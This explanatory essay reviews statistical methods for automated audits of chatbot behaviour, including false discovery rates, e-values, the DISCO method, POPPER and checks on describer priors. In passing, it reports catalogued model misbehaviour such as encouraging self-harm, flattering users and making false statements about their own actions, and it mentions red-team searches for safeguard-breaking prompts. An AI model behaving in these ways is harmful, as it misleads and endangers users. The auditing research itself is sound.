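An agent that rarely accepts a false hypothesis can still report mostly false behaviours. Suppose it tests 1,000 hypotheses about a chatbot, of which 20 are true. It confirms all 20 and wrongly accepts 49 (5%) of the other 980, so 71% of its 69 findings are false. Google DeepMind's control, in which an agent compared a model with itself, can't measure this share, which depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. Madras and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, estimated the share of false findings for five search methods that rely on a language model's judgement, then built a method called DISCO to limit it.

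### Examples and patterns

A claimed pattern, such as "prompts about gentle cats produce more orange cats than prompts about angry ones", can turn out to be false, and one picture of an orange cat isn't enough to establish it. People who search for prompts that break a model's safeguards, by contrast, often need only one example, because a successful attack is real however the model responds to other prompts.

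Madras and colleagues define a behaviour through a null hypothesis, a precise statement that the behaviour is absent. In one of their examples, the null hypothesis is that at most 20% of a model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words. Reporting the behaviour means rejecting the null hypothesis, so the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported behaviours whose null hypothesis is true. The FDR is an average over possible runs, so the share of false reports in a single run can be higher. For example, if a method with an FDR of 10% reports one behaviour per run, that behaviour may be false in one run out of ten.

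### Five methods without statistical tests

The experiments covered five tasks. The two text tasks were to find dishes whose recipes are shorter in English than in French, and disputed subjects on which a model uses no hedging words. The three image tasks were to find conditions that affect the colour of cats, the hand that people use, and whether a model can complete a symmetrical pattern.

| Method | How it searches | FDR, text | FDR, images |
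|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Asks the model under study to describe its own behaviour | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Uniform probing | Spreads queries evenly over a fixed list of categories | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Repeated-sample probing | Covers fewer categories and sends each query several times | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive red teaming | Writes edge cases in small batches, using the replies to earlier batches | 0.45 | 0.51 |
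| Investigator agent | Keeps a log of every query and reply, and uses it to plan queries and write findings | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The rates ranged from roughly 0.4 to 1 when averaged over all the tasks, and from 0.08 to 1.00 in single settings. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 0.83 when Gemini 3.5 Flash ran the search and 0.08 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so a rate measured with one describer may not apply to another.

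Some of the false findings were far from the truth. Asking the image model gpt-image-2 about itself led to the claim that it often fails to complete dense or intricate patterns, but it then completed 99 out of 100 correctly. An investigator agent reported that the same model had trouble with Chinese characters, but the model got 95 out of 100 right.

### Estimating the rate by replication

Madras and colleagues tried to replicate the reported behaviours, because nobody has a list of a model's true behaviours to check them against. For each one, a verifying agent that had not seen the search wrote 100 new queries and was told to try both to prove and to disprove the claim. A statistical test on the replies gave a p-value.

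The simplest estimate of the FDR is the share of findings with a p-value above 0.05. But if a real effect is small, 100 queries may be too few to confirm it, and this count would treat it as false. The main results therefore use the Storey estimator:

estimated FDR = (number of p-values above λ) / (R × (1 − λ))

Here R is the number of findings and λ is 0.5. When a null hypothesis is exactly true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so about half of the false findings should have p-values above 0.5, while true findings rarely do. If three out of ten findings have p-values above 0.5, there are probably about six false ones, and the estimate is 3/(10 × 0.5) = 0.6.

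Storey's formula overestimates the FDR when claims are badly wrong. The Chinese-character claim had a p-value of 0.98, and claims like it land above 0.5 nearly every time instead of half the time, so the formula counts them almost twice. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, therefore treat it as an upper bound. On the hedging task, the formula gave an FDR of 1.00 for self-report, and the simple count gave 0.81. Across all the text tasks, the two estimates were closer, at 0.93 and 0.84 for self-report and 0.27 and 0.38 for the investigator agent, so the high rates don't depend on the choice of estimator.

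### Evidence as winnings

To limit the FDR, Madras and colleagues measure evidence with e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the expected payout is at most $1, so the chance of receiving $20 or more is at most 5%. A large payout is therefore evidence against the null.

The researcher can stake the winnings again on new data, which multiplies the e-values from successive rounds. The 5% limit holds even if the researcher checks the product after every round and stops when it is high. P-values don't allow this, because someone who keeps collecting data and checking an ordinary p-value will eventually reject a true null hypothesis, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

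Standard tests produce p-values, so DISCO converts them with

E = κp^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher fixes in advance. The conversion is valid because, as *E-values* (2019) notes, κp^(κ−1) averages exactly 1 over all p from 0 to 1. With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes E = 0.5/√p:

| p-value | E with κ = 0.5 | E with κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
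| 0.01 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 317 |

A smaller κ gives lower e-values for weak results and higher ones for strong results. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of only 5 or 8 here, well below 1/p, or 100, to which e-values are sometimes compared. The lower value is the tradeoff for being able to combine evidence and stop at any time.

### The eBH rule

After the e-values are in, the eBH rule decides which hypotheses to report. Wang and Ramdas (2020) introduced it in *False discovery rate control with e-values* as a counterpart to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In the version that Madras and colleagues use, the researcher sets the permitted FDR, α, and the largest number of hypotheses the search might test, K. The rule sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

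k × (k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α

It then reports the top k hypotheses. Equivalently, the k-th largest e-value must be at least K/(αk). Suppose α = 0.1 and the three largest e-values are 120, 60 and 20, with the rest too small to matter:

| k | e-value | Needed with room for 10 hypotheses | Needed with room for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 20 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

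With room for 10 hypotheses, the rule reports two behaviours. With room for 20, the same evidence yields none.

The following argument shows that eBH keeps the FDR at or below α. If eBH reports k of the K hypotheses, each reported hypothesis has an e-value E of at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most αE/K. Each false finding adds 1/k, and so at most αE/K, to the share of findings that are false. A false hypothesis has an expected e-value of at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the expected share of false findings is at most α.

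This argument does not require the hypotheses to be independent. That suits behaviour searches, where hypotheses such as "gentle cats are orange" and "patient cats are orange" are likely to be true or false together. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), dependence can inflate the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure by a factor of up to about log K, or roughly 5 for 100 hypotheses.

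Madras and colleagues first added eBH to the five existing methods. Each method used half of its queries to find hypotheses and the other half to test them. With α = 0.1, the average FDR fell to between 0.00 and 0.02 on text and between 0.07 and 0.19 on images. True findings fell by 36% on average, because the search had fewer queries and the tests produced too little evidence for some true behaviours.

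### Counting the hypotheses afterwards

To recover some of these lost findings, DISCO sets K in eBH to the number of hypotheses it actually tested. On the recipe task, it has 900 queries and uses 30 per round, so it could test up to 30 hypotheses. If it uses some rounds to retest promising hypotheses and tests only 12 different ones, eBH with K = 12 requires e-values only 40% as large as with K = 30.

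But a researcher can't just count the hypotheses after the search, because the search might stop at a lucky moment. Suppose an agent tests up to ten hypotheses, all false, with fair, all-or-nothing $1 bets. The first bet pays $10 with a probability of 1 in 10, the second pays $20 with a probability of 1 in 20, and so on. The agent stops as soon as one pays, and applies eBH with α = 0.1 to the K hypotheses tested so far. A win on the third bet pays $30, which is what the rule requires for three hypotheses. The agent therefore reports a false behaviour whenever any bet pays, which happens 26% of the time, even though α is 10%. The proof no longer works because K is now smaller when a false hypothesis gets lucky early.

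DISCO prevents this by restricting what the part of the system that chooses hypotheses, called the selector, can see and do. Each round has five steps:

1. The selector returns to an earlier hypothesis or proposes a new one.
2. If the hypothesis is new, an agent fixes the statistical test, the baseline and the direction of the effect before anyone sends a query.
3. A separate call to a language model writes the queries. It sees the hypothesis and the queries already used for it, but no replies.
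4. The model under study answers, and a judge decides which replies show the behaviour.
5. The test gives a p-value, which DISCO converts and multiplies into the hypothesis's running e-value.

DISCO shows the selector only which of three bands each e-value is in, not the replies. In these experiments, the bands were below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, and 50 or more. The selector can't distinguish an e-value of 2 from one of 45, so it can't stop when a false hypothesis's e-value has risen just far enough. DISCO also stops querying a hypothesis when its e-value reaches 50 or after three rounds.

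Freezing lets Madras and colleagues divide the possible errors into two parts:

FDR ≤ αA + KH

H is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the upper limit, and K is the largest number of hypotheses the search could test. A is the expected final e-value of a false hypothesis that stays below the limit. Because the selector sees only bands, the number of hypotheses it tested gives no further information about where in its band a false hypothesis ended, so the eBH proof works again for hypotheses that stay below the limit. For example, with α = 0.05, κ = 0.5, a limit of 200, three rounds and K = 30, A is 1.00 and H is 0.00006. The FDR is at most 0.05 × 1.00 + 30 × 0.00006, or about 0.052. With κ = 0.2 and a limit of 50, false hypotheses reach the limit more often and the bound rises to 0.12. DISCO can compensate by running eBH with a stricter α.

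In the experiments, Madras and colleagues used a version of the bound that they calculated after each run. It keeps the FDR at or below 10% as long as no false hypothesis reaches the limit, which they estimate is true about 97% of the time. The other 3% could raise the overall FDR to about 13%.

### DISCO's gain

This table compares DISCO with the investigator agent and with two similar searches. One search uses eBH with a fixed K. The other has no FDR guarantee and reports any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10. A finding counts as true if it replicated with a p-value of at most 0.05.

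| Method | True findings per run, text | FDR, text | True findings per run, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.01 | 0.27 | 3.53 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.03 | 0.02 | 2.38 | 0.10 |
| Search with fixed K | 4.39 | 0.01 | 4.11 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.11 | 0.00 | 6.92 | 0.01 |
| Report at an e-value of 10 | 7.86 | 0.01 | 5.92 | 0.01 |

DISCO produced over 60% more true findings than the search with a fixed K. Its lead over the investigator agent is harder to interpret, because that agent could list only a limited number of findings.

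DISCO did not do well on the symmetry task, where it averaged 1.05 true findings. The investigator agent without eBH averaged 2.25, but 41% of its findings were false. DISCO had 400 queries for this task and used 50 per round, which allowed only eight rounds.

Hiding the replies from the selector did not seem to hurt the search. DISCO's results are averages over two versions. One hides the replies, as described above, and the other gives the selector exact e-values and summaries of the replies, which loosens the bound. The version with hidden replies made 8.94 true findings on text, compared with 5.28 for the other. On images the difference was small (7.04 and 6.80).

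Reporting behaviours at an e-value of 10 did about as well as DISCO, probably because the language models proposed many true hypotheses. In a simulation where true behaviours were sparse, this rule exceeded the permitted FDR and DISCO didn't. A search for rare and surprising behaviour may be closer to the simulation than to questions about orange cats.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The guarantee applies to the null hypothesis that DISCO tested, which may differ from the finding it reports. On the recipe task, agents had to state that English recipes for some type of dish are shorter than French ones. Because English recipes are usually longer, DISCO tested only whether this was true in more than 10% of pairs. The finding "English soup recipes are shorter" could therefore pass even if it were true of only a quarter of soups.

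The verifying agent chose its own baseline, so a replication may not test quite the same claim as the original report. For example, gpt-image-2 was reported to complete circles correctly more than 90% of the time. It completed 100 out of 100, and Madras and colleagues give a p-value of 0.047. Against a 90% baseline, the p-value would be about 0.00003, so the verifier presumably used a stricter one. Some methods exceeded the 10% FDR limit even with eBH. Self-report had an FDR of 0.29 on the handedness task, and Madras and colleagues suggest that some of its hypotheses were not properly testable.

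The judge can also be wrong. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5% of replies and the baseline is 10%. If the judge catches every case but also flags 10% of the other replies, it will report the behaviour in 14.5% of all replies. With enough replies, the test will reject the null hypothesis, and a replication with the same judge will give the same result. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops tests that account for an imperfect judge and compares them with a test that uses only human labels.

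Even a correctly measured pattern may not hold for other prompts. The same language model ran the search and the verification, so both sets of queries may differ in similar ways from what users write. Madras and colleagues leave this question to future work.

A low FDR also doesn't mean that the findings are interesting. The agent in the cat task was told to look for a bias towards orange cats, so the experiment did not test whether DISCO could notice a behaviour that nobody had named. DISCO made 13.2 true findings per run on the handedness task, but this number doesn't show how many were variations on the same few patterns.

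### POPPER and other tests of machine-written hypotheses

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, also used e-values to test hypotheses. Their system, POPPER, takes a broad hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", and an agent designs several narrower tests of it on existing data. For this hypothesis, the first test had a p-value of 1 and so an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and an e-value of 5.33, which brought the product of the e-values to 2.67. A later test raised the product to 30.78, above the 10 needed for a 10% error rate.

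POPPER limits the type I error rate, the chance of accepting a given false hypothesis, rather than the FDR. That is the right choice for a developer with a single question, but if someone tests 1,000 hypotheses of which 20 are true, a 10% error rate would still let through about 98 of the 980 false ones.

POPPER's guarantee also requires that if the broad null hypothesis is true, every narrower one is true as well. This condition is hard to meet for chatbot behaviour. A new version that isn't more flattering overall could still open more replies with a compliment if it flatters less in other ways. Madras and colleagues avoided narrower hypotheses for this reason. In POPPER, a language model checks each proposed test for relevance. On data that Huang and colleagues scrambled so that no hypothesis was true, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of hypotheses with this check and 13% to 34% without it.

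The choice of language model also mattered. POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one collection when it used Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 8% when it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among the failures that Huang and colleagues examined, the most common cause was a misinterpreted p-value (35.9%). *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that current agents lack reliable statistical reasoning, and that training on tasks with verified answers substantially improves it. DISCO's agents choose from a short list of standard tests, which makes such mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

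Zhou and colleagues ask more broadly whether a model performs badly on any sufficiently large group of inputs. An auditor bets against one suspected group after another, and the winnings accumulate across all of them. Sometimes as few as 20 observations are enough to conclude that a weak group exists. The procedure doesn't have to identify that group, so a developer would still need to find and describe the failure.

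Researchers don't all define false discoveries the same way. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) tests hypotheses on held-out data and defines the false discovery rate as the share of accepted hypotheses that experts reject. A true hypothesis that contradicts what experts believe could therefore count as false, so this definition is poorly suited to a search for the unexpected.

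### Testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it

None of these guarantees holds if an agent uses the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it. Suppose the agent reads 40 replies and looks at 20 unrelated properties, none of which really differs between two chatbots. At least one property will still appear to differ, with a p-value below 0.05, 64% of the time. If the agent makes that property its hypothesis and tests it on the same replies, it will find the same difference again. If it tests the hypothesis on new replies, the hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing.

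DISCO avoids this by sending new queries in every round, since a chatbot can always produce more replies. A fixed collection, such as last month's conversations, can run out of unused data. Once an agent has seen how one hypothesis did on the held-out part, the result can influence its next hypothesis, so the held-out part is no longer new. POPPER's design agent therefore sees only the names and descriptions of the data tables, not their contents.

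Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, goes further and runs code written by a language model in an environment without the validation files. The code could not read them even when given their exact location. Leaving the files out doesn't help if the model can get the same data elsewhere, for example from a public software library.

Sargsyan's system also has to decide on each hypothesis as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow. Each test uses up some of the permitted error, and each discovery restores part of it. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, the system kept the FDR near 1%, while testing each hypothesis at the usual 5% level gave an FDR of 41%. The proof assumes that the p-values of false hypotheses are independent of the others, which is often untrue when behaviours overlap.

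Rewording a hypothesis creates a similar problem. If an agent finds that gentle cats are often orange but gentle kittens aren't, it may change "gentle cats" to "gentle adult cats" and try to keep the evidence from the pictures it has already checked. But it chose the new wording because of those pictures, so the e-value has to start again at 1. Madras and colleagues leave open whether a method could allow such changes or the reuse of data and still limit the FDR.

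## Whether the categories are new or come from the describer

DISCO limits the share of reported behaviours that aren't real, but a real behaviour can still be one that anyone would have thought to check for. "New" can mean at least three things. A behaviour is new to the developer if nobody who built the model knew about it. It is unpredicted if the describer would not have suggested it without reading the data. It is conceptually new if existing concepts can't express it, so people need a new term or a long explanation to recognise examples.

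A behaviour can be hard to predict without being conceptually new. The wiki page *rare llm behaviours*, on the forum LessWrong, collects oddities that specialists know about but that aren't obvious to people who simply work with the models. According to one entry, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 models habitually mention goblins, gremlins and other small creatures. A describer guessing how two chatbots differ would probably not suggest this, but the habit involves no new concept, because "often mentions goblins" describes it completely. Flattery, by contrast, can be easy to guess even when the developer doesn't know the model does it.

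Outsiders rarely know which behaviours a developer was already aware of. But anyone with access to the describer can ask it for hypotheses without showing it the data, to test whether a behaviour was unpredicted.

### Removing the examples

Liu, Yu and He (2024) ran this test on five classification tasks in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*. In four of them, the describer, GPT-4o, wrote hypotheses about what distinguishes unhealthy online comments, funny Reddit posts, genuine hotel reviews and X-rays that show pneumonia. In the fifth, it had to describe the cases in which GPT-4o itself hallucinated when asked whether an object was in a picture.

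In both conditions, GPT-4o read a description of the task. In one, it also read some labelled examples, 30 in the simplest method. GPT-4o then used each hypothesis to classify held-out items. The two classes were the same size, so guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the average accuracy over the five tasks, for the best hypothesis and for all of them.

| Method | Best, no examples | Best, with examples | Average, no examples | Average, with examples |
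|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct prompt | 68.62% | 68.56% | 62.12% | 62.72% |
| Repeated refinement of the top-ranked hypotheses | 70.38% | 70.20% | 66.76% | 66.68% |
| HypoGeniC, which learns from misclassified examples | 68.66% | 67.18% | 63.76% | 63.04% |

The examples made almost no difference. On the hallucination task, the best hypothesis from a direct prompt was right 63.7% of the time without examples and 63.8% with them. Two other describers, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave similar results.

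GPT-4o could have written different hypotheses each time and still reached the same accuracy. For example, a hypothesis about the length of hotel reviews and another about their level of detail could each be right 68% of the time. GPT-4o might also have classified the items from its own knowledge, whatever the hypothesis. To check this, Liu and colleagues removed the task from the judge's instructions and asked only whether each item matched the description. On average, the examples still made little difference.

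The data did help GPT-4o refine its hypotheses. Even when it was given no examples, it was given the accuracy of its earlier hypotheses on a validation set, and refinement raised the average accuracy from 62.12% to 66.76%. In these tasks, data was more useful for selecting hypotheses than for suggesting them. D3 also gained a great deal from its judge, but in D3 a describer that read the texts did far better than a fixed list.

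### Swapping the labels

Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o examples with every label reversed, so that fake hotel reviews were labelled genuine and genuine ones fake. The accuracy of its hypotheses fell only from 68.56% to 65.15%. Hypotheses that followed the reversed labels would have described the wrong class and, if otherwise as good as before, would have been about 31% accurate. Accuracy with reversed labels was 67.49% when each example came directly before its label instead of in a group with others of its class.

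Hotel reviews were a partial exception. Reversing their labels changed nearly half of the predictions that GPT-4o made from several hypotheses together, so it had clearly used some information from the examples.

In a smaller experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o six examples that were supposed to show positive sentiment, but replaced up to five of them with negative ones. GPT-4o wrote a hypothesis and listed the examples that supported it. Even when five were negative, it typically cited only the one positive example.

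The describer was arguably sensible to ignore those examples, because the task description specified what to look for and the labels were wrong. When it compares two chatbots, it has less basis for expecting a particular result, since the task doesn't specify which should be more flattering. But calling one of them the "new version" can also create an expectation.

GPT-4o also rated the novelty of the hypotheses from 1 to 5. Those written without examples averaged 2.67, and those written with examples averaged 2.45. The gap is small and comes mostly from HypoGeniC. GPT-4o had written the higher-rated group entirely from its prior, so such ratings don't measure whether a hypothesis is unpredicted. Nine people who compared pairs of hypotheses on three of the tasks also slightly preferred the ones written without examples.

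### Later evidence that data helps

These results date from December 2024, and people have written at length about subjects such as fake reviews and pneumonia. Later work suggests that data contributes more when a system tests its hypotheses and uses the results to write better ones.

ExperiGen, the system in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, works this way. The paper compares it with GPT-4o answering directly, without any hypotheses. If the hypotheses only restated information GPT-4o could already use, they should add little accuracy. On the main test sets, ExperiGen was more accurate than direct answers on all ten tasks, while HypoGeniC was more accurate than direct answers on only four. In predicting which replies would change someone's mind on a Reddit forum, direct answers were right 65% of the time, HypoGeniC 61% and ExperiGen 77.5%.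 Part of ExperiGen's gain may come from being able to combine its hypotheses using a regression model fitted to labelled data, since the direct answers used no labels.

Some of ExperiGen's findings would be hard to discover by reading a few examples. On the same forum, being among the first to reply raised the chance of changing the poster's mind from 9.5% to 19.9%. A describer might guess that speed helps, but it could establish this only by comparing when all the replies in each discussion were posted.

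Five senior academics reviewed 25 of the hypotheses about persuasion and rated 88% of them as novel. A literature search covering all the tasks found that about 60% of the statistically significant hypotheses were already in peer-reviewed work. The two figures cover different sets of hypotheses, but they suggest that expert judgments of novelty can't replace a literature search.

A hypothesis that comes from the data can also mislead. Another method produced the hypothesis that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" identifies Republican speakers in the US Congress, which few people would have predicted. Most uses of the phrase come from whichever party has the majority, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the phrase identified Democrats instead.

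### WeirdChat

Researchers can also limit novelty before any describer is involved, by choosing where to search. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation Transluce in July 2026, catalogues over 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open-weight models, with more than 175,000 transcripts. The patterns range from fairly harmless, such as making up a user's name, to dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm.

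The researchers first chose the broad areas to search: harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behaviour, harmful or illegal advice, misinformation, and false statements about the model's own actions. They then searched for single prompts that would produce such behaviour. One method used access to a model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and another wrote and tested prompts in large numbers. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each reply. People reviewed its decisions, and a language model revised the questions until the judge agreed with the reviewers. An early version of the judge had counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. Gemma 4 31B is also one of the six models in the catalogue, so it judged some of its own replies.

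Clustering came last and grouped similar prompts that had already produced a behaviour the judge checked for. It could therefore reveal new situations in which a model misbehaves, but was unlikely to reveal a new kind of misbehaviour. The figure of 1,300 is closer to a count of situations than of behaviours. The researchers also sampled many more replies to estimate how often each pattern occurs, and the rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%.

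At least one finding doesn't clearly belong to any of the chosen areas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't yet know why. Models are known to sometimes reply in the wrong language, but nobody would have guessed that this question would trigger it.

### New categories and surprising instances

Many other surprising findings are also examples of familiar patterns. Without any data, a describer could predict that a chatbot reuses names in its stories, but not that one of them is Elias Thorne. It could also predict that editing facts has side effects and that a model overuses certain words, but not that the side effects involve Belarus or that the words include "goblins".

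Whether a finding counts as unpredicted depends on how specific the description is. Someone could easily guess that a model's stories lack variety, but probably not that it calls its heroes Elias Thorne. Any sufficiently detailed statement is hard to predict, including almost worthless ones such as "uses more semicolons in replies about cheese". Detail is useful when it helps a developer find a cause or reproduce a fault.

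The "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic saw when two copies of Claude talked to each other comes closer to a new category, since Anthropic had to coin a name for it, but ordinary terms such as "gratitude" and "spiritual language" describe most of it. The novelty of a category is probably a matter of degree, because people can usually describe an unfamiliar behaviour by combining familiar words.

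### Asking a model what is surprising

A list of 1,300 patterns is too long for most people to read, so WeirdChat uses a language model to rank them by how surprising or dangerous they are. Kempf et al. and Google DeepMind also had language models judge which findings were interesting.

Using a rating model is circular if the aim is to find behaviour that language models wouldn't predict, because the rating model was trained on much the same kind of text as the describer. It may give high ratings to behaviours already known for being interesting, such as deception, and low ratings to behaviours unlike anything in its training text. WeirdChat's ranking also combines surprise with danger, so a predictable but harmful behaviour can rank above a surprising but harmless one.

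Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, measure surprise by comparing a model's answers before and after it sees the evidence. They ask the model n times whether a hypothesis is true, without showing it any results, and count the number of "true" answers, a. An agent then tests the hypothesis on real data. The researchers show the model the results, ask n more times and count the "true" answers again, b. They represent the model's belief before and after the test by two probability distributions, whose averages are

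before = (1 + a) / (2 + n)

after = (1 + a + b) / (2 + 2n)

The result counts as a surprise if the average moves from one side of 0.5 to the other, or reaches 0.5 exactly. Suppose the model answers "true" eight times out of ten before the test and once out of ten afterwards. The average falls from 9/12 = 0.75 to 10/22 = 0.45, which is a surprise. If it instead answers "true" four times afterwards, the average is 13/22 = 0.59, which isn't a surprise even though most of the new answers are "false", because the formula gives the old answers equal weight.

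The system searches for hypotheses that lead to surprises, focusing more on lines of investigation that have already produced some. To compare this measure of surprise with asking the model directly, the researchers also ran three other kinds of search, which rewarded hypotheses the model called surprising, interesting or useful. People with master's degrees or doctorates in science and technology then rated 1,620 hypotheses from the four kinds of search.

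| What the search rewarded | Share that surprised people | Average human rating of interest |
|---|---|---|
| A change in the model's belief | 67% | 0.73 |
| The model calling the hypothesis surprising | 11% | 0.76 |
| The model calling it interesting | 15% | 0.74 |
| The model calling it useful | 21% | 0.73 |

A model's direct opinion about what is surprising was therefore a very poor guide, probably in part because the direct question didn't require the model to predict the result before seeing it. People rated all four searches almost equally interesting, so "interesting" may be too vague to guide a search.

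This measure directly tests whether a finding was unpredicted, but the model's prior still affects the search because the model writes the hypotheses. Among the surprises, the data more often contradicted a claim that the model's prior favoured than supported one that it disfavoured. For chatbots, a comparable surprise would be that a new version is not more cautious than the old one. That might be useful to a developer, but the category, caution, would still have come from the describer.

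### Surprise for numerical findings

Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, apply a similar idea to correlations. GPT-4o reads the names and descriptions of two variables and predicts their correlation r, a number from −1 to 1. The researchers use the probabilities that GPT-4o gives to different numbers to build a smooth distribution p(r). The surprise of an observed correlation is

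surprise = −ln p(observed r)

If GPT-4o predicts a correlation of about 0.7 between temperature and ice cream sales, an observed value of 0.8 is not very surprising. A value of −0.2 is much more surprising if the model predicted 0.5.

The method needs a realistic measure of the model's uncertainty. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a mean and standard deviation, it gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 74% of cases, and the resulting 95% intervals contained the true correlation only 49.1% of the time. They instead tuned the width of the distribution on 300 other correlations, which raised the intervals' coverage to 89.2%.

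They then mixed 15 correlations that experts had marked as worth investigating with 100 random ones, all from public data about Chicago. Eight of the ten correlations ranked most surprising were the experts' choices. Ranking by strength instead put none of the experts' choices in the top ten, because the strongest correlations tend to be trivial.

One of the highest-ranked findings was that bike-sharing stations are more common in wealthier areas. GPT-4o treated this as surprising, although other researchers had already studied it. Gong and Castro Fernandez also point out that a model may have more knowledge than the experts and dismiss a correlation they would find informative, or misinterpret a familiar relationship and label it surprising.

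The same calculation could work for a behavioural diff. Before reading any replies, the describer would predict how much more often the new chatbot uses tables, offers further help or refuses. The analyst would then start with the differences that the describer predicted least accurately.

### Labels for random groups

A describer may also produce a label when there is nothing to describe. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models*, tested this with the short self-descriptions of 38,639 Twitter users who had mentioned Donald Trump in September 2020. They made ten clusters with each of three ordinary methods, and ten more by assigning users at random. They gave ChatGPT the ten most common words and 20 descriptions from each cluster, and told it to answer "None" if a cluster was meaningless.

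It never answered "None" for the random clusters. The names it gave them included "Political Interests and Personal Identities", "Polarized Political Views" and "Mixed MAGA Supporters and Resistors". These names aren't exactly false, since most of the users were interested in politics, but each fits the other clusters just as well. The 39 human reviewers sometimes answered "None", but they also gave many of the random clusters political names.

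The experiment used an older model and showed it only texts from inside the cluster. Clio's describer also sees texts from nearby clusters, which should make such general labels less likely. Still, allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", as Anthropic advises, may not be enough if the describer rarely gives that answer.

Miller and Alexander recommend always running the same analysis on random clusters, because the ratings for a real cluster mean little without that comparison. They also counted the words that were unusually common in each cluster, a check that doesn't depend on a describer. The random clusters they list had at most two such words each, while the clusters made from a language model's embeddings had between 129 and 270.

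A label can also be accurate without revealing anything about the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and, as a null case, on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. Llama 3.1 70B described a sample of the features, and the researchers measured how well it could use each description to recognise text that activates the feature. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

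The randomised models' features tended to respond to one or a few words, which made them easy to describe. The descriptions were correct about the text but gave no information about what a model had learned. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routine comparisons with randomised models.

### Separating the data from the prior

Researchers can use several controls to check whether a hypothesis came from the data, and some have already applied these, or close equivalents, to model behaviour.

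| Control | Sign that a hypothesis comes from the prior | Use on model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No data | The describer suggests it anyway | Liu and colleagues, on hallucinations; VibeCheck, with a preset list of differences |
| Shuffled groups | The describer also reports it for random groups | Google DeepMind, in a similar test that compared a model with itself |
| Swapped labels | The claim stays with the label instead of moving with the texts | Liu and colleagues, on hallucinations |
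| Several describers | Only one describer reports it | Kwon and Zou, who had three models label the same texts |
| Predictions in advance | The describer already expected it | Agarwal and colleagues used scientific and economic data instead |

The no-data control needs many runs. If the describer suggests "more flattering" in one out of ten runs without data, a single run will probably miss it. After 30 runs, the chance that it has never appeared is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Overlap between the lists produced with and without data doesn't prove that the describer didn't use the data, because an expected difference can also be visible in the replies.

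Shuffling gives a rough measure of how much a describer's report is worth. Suppose an analyst mixes the replies of two chatbots, splits them at random and asks for a difference, many times over. If the describer reports a certain hypothesis in a share q of these runs, then its appearance in the real comparison can multiply the odds that the difference exists by at most

1/q

If "more flattering" appears in 60% of the shuffled runs, the factor is at most 1.7, so nearly all the evidence has to come from the judge. The factor could be as high as 50 for "often mentions goblins" if that description appears in 2% of the shuffled runs.

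An analyst could swap the labels on the eight replies about eggs, rice, routers and laptops, telling the describer that the four old replies came from the new version and the four new ones from the old. A describer that goes by the replies will then write that the old version compliments the user. If it writes instead that the new version is more flattering, it is relying on an expectation about new chatbots.

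Using several describers helps identify the quirks of any one model. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) found that older, simpler models produced labels with somewhat different meanings from those of newer, larger models. The contents of the prompt mattered most, especially the cluster's key terms. But agreement between describers is weak evidence that a label came from the data, because models trained on similar text are likely to share biases.

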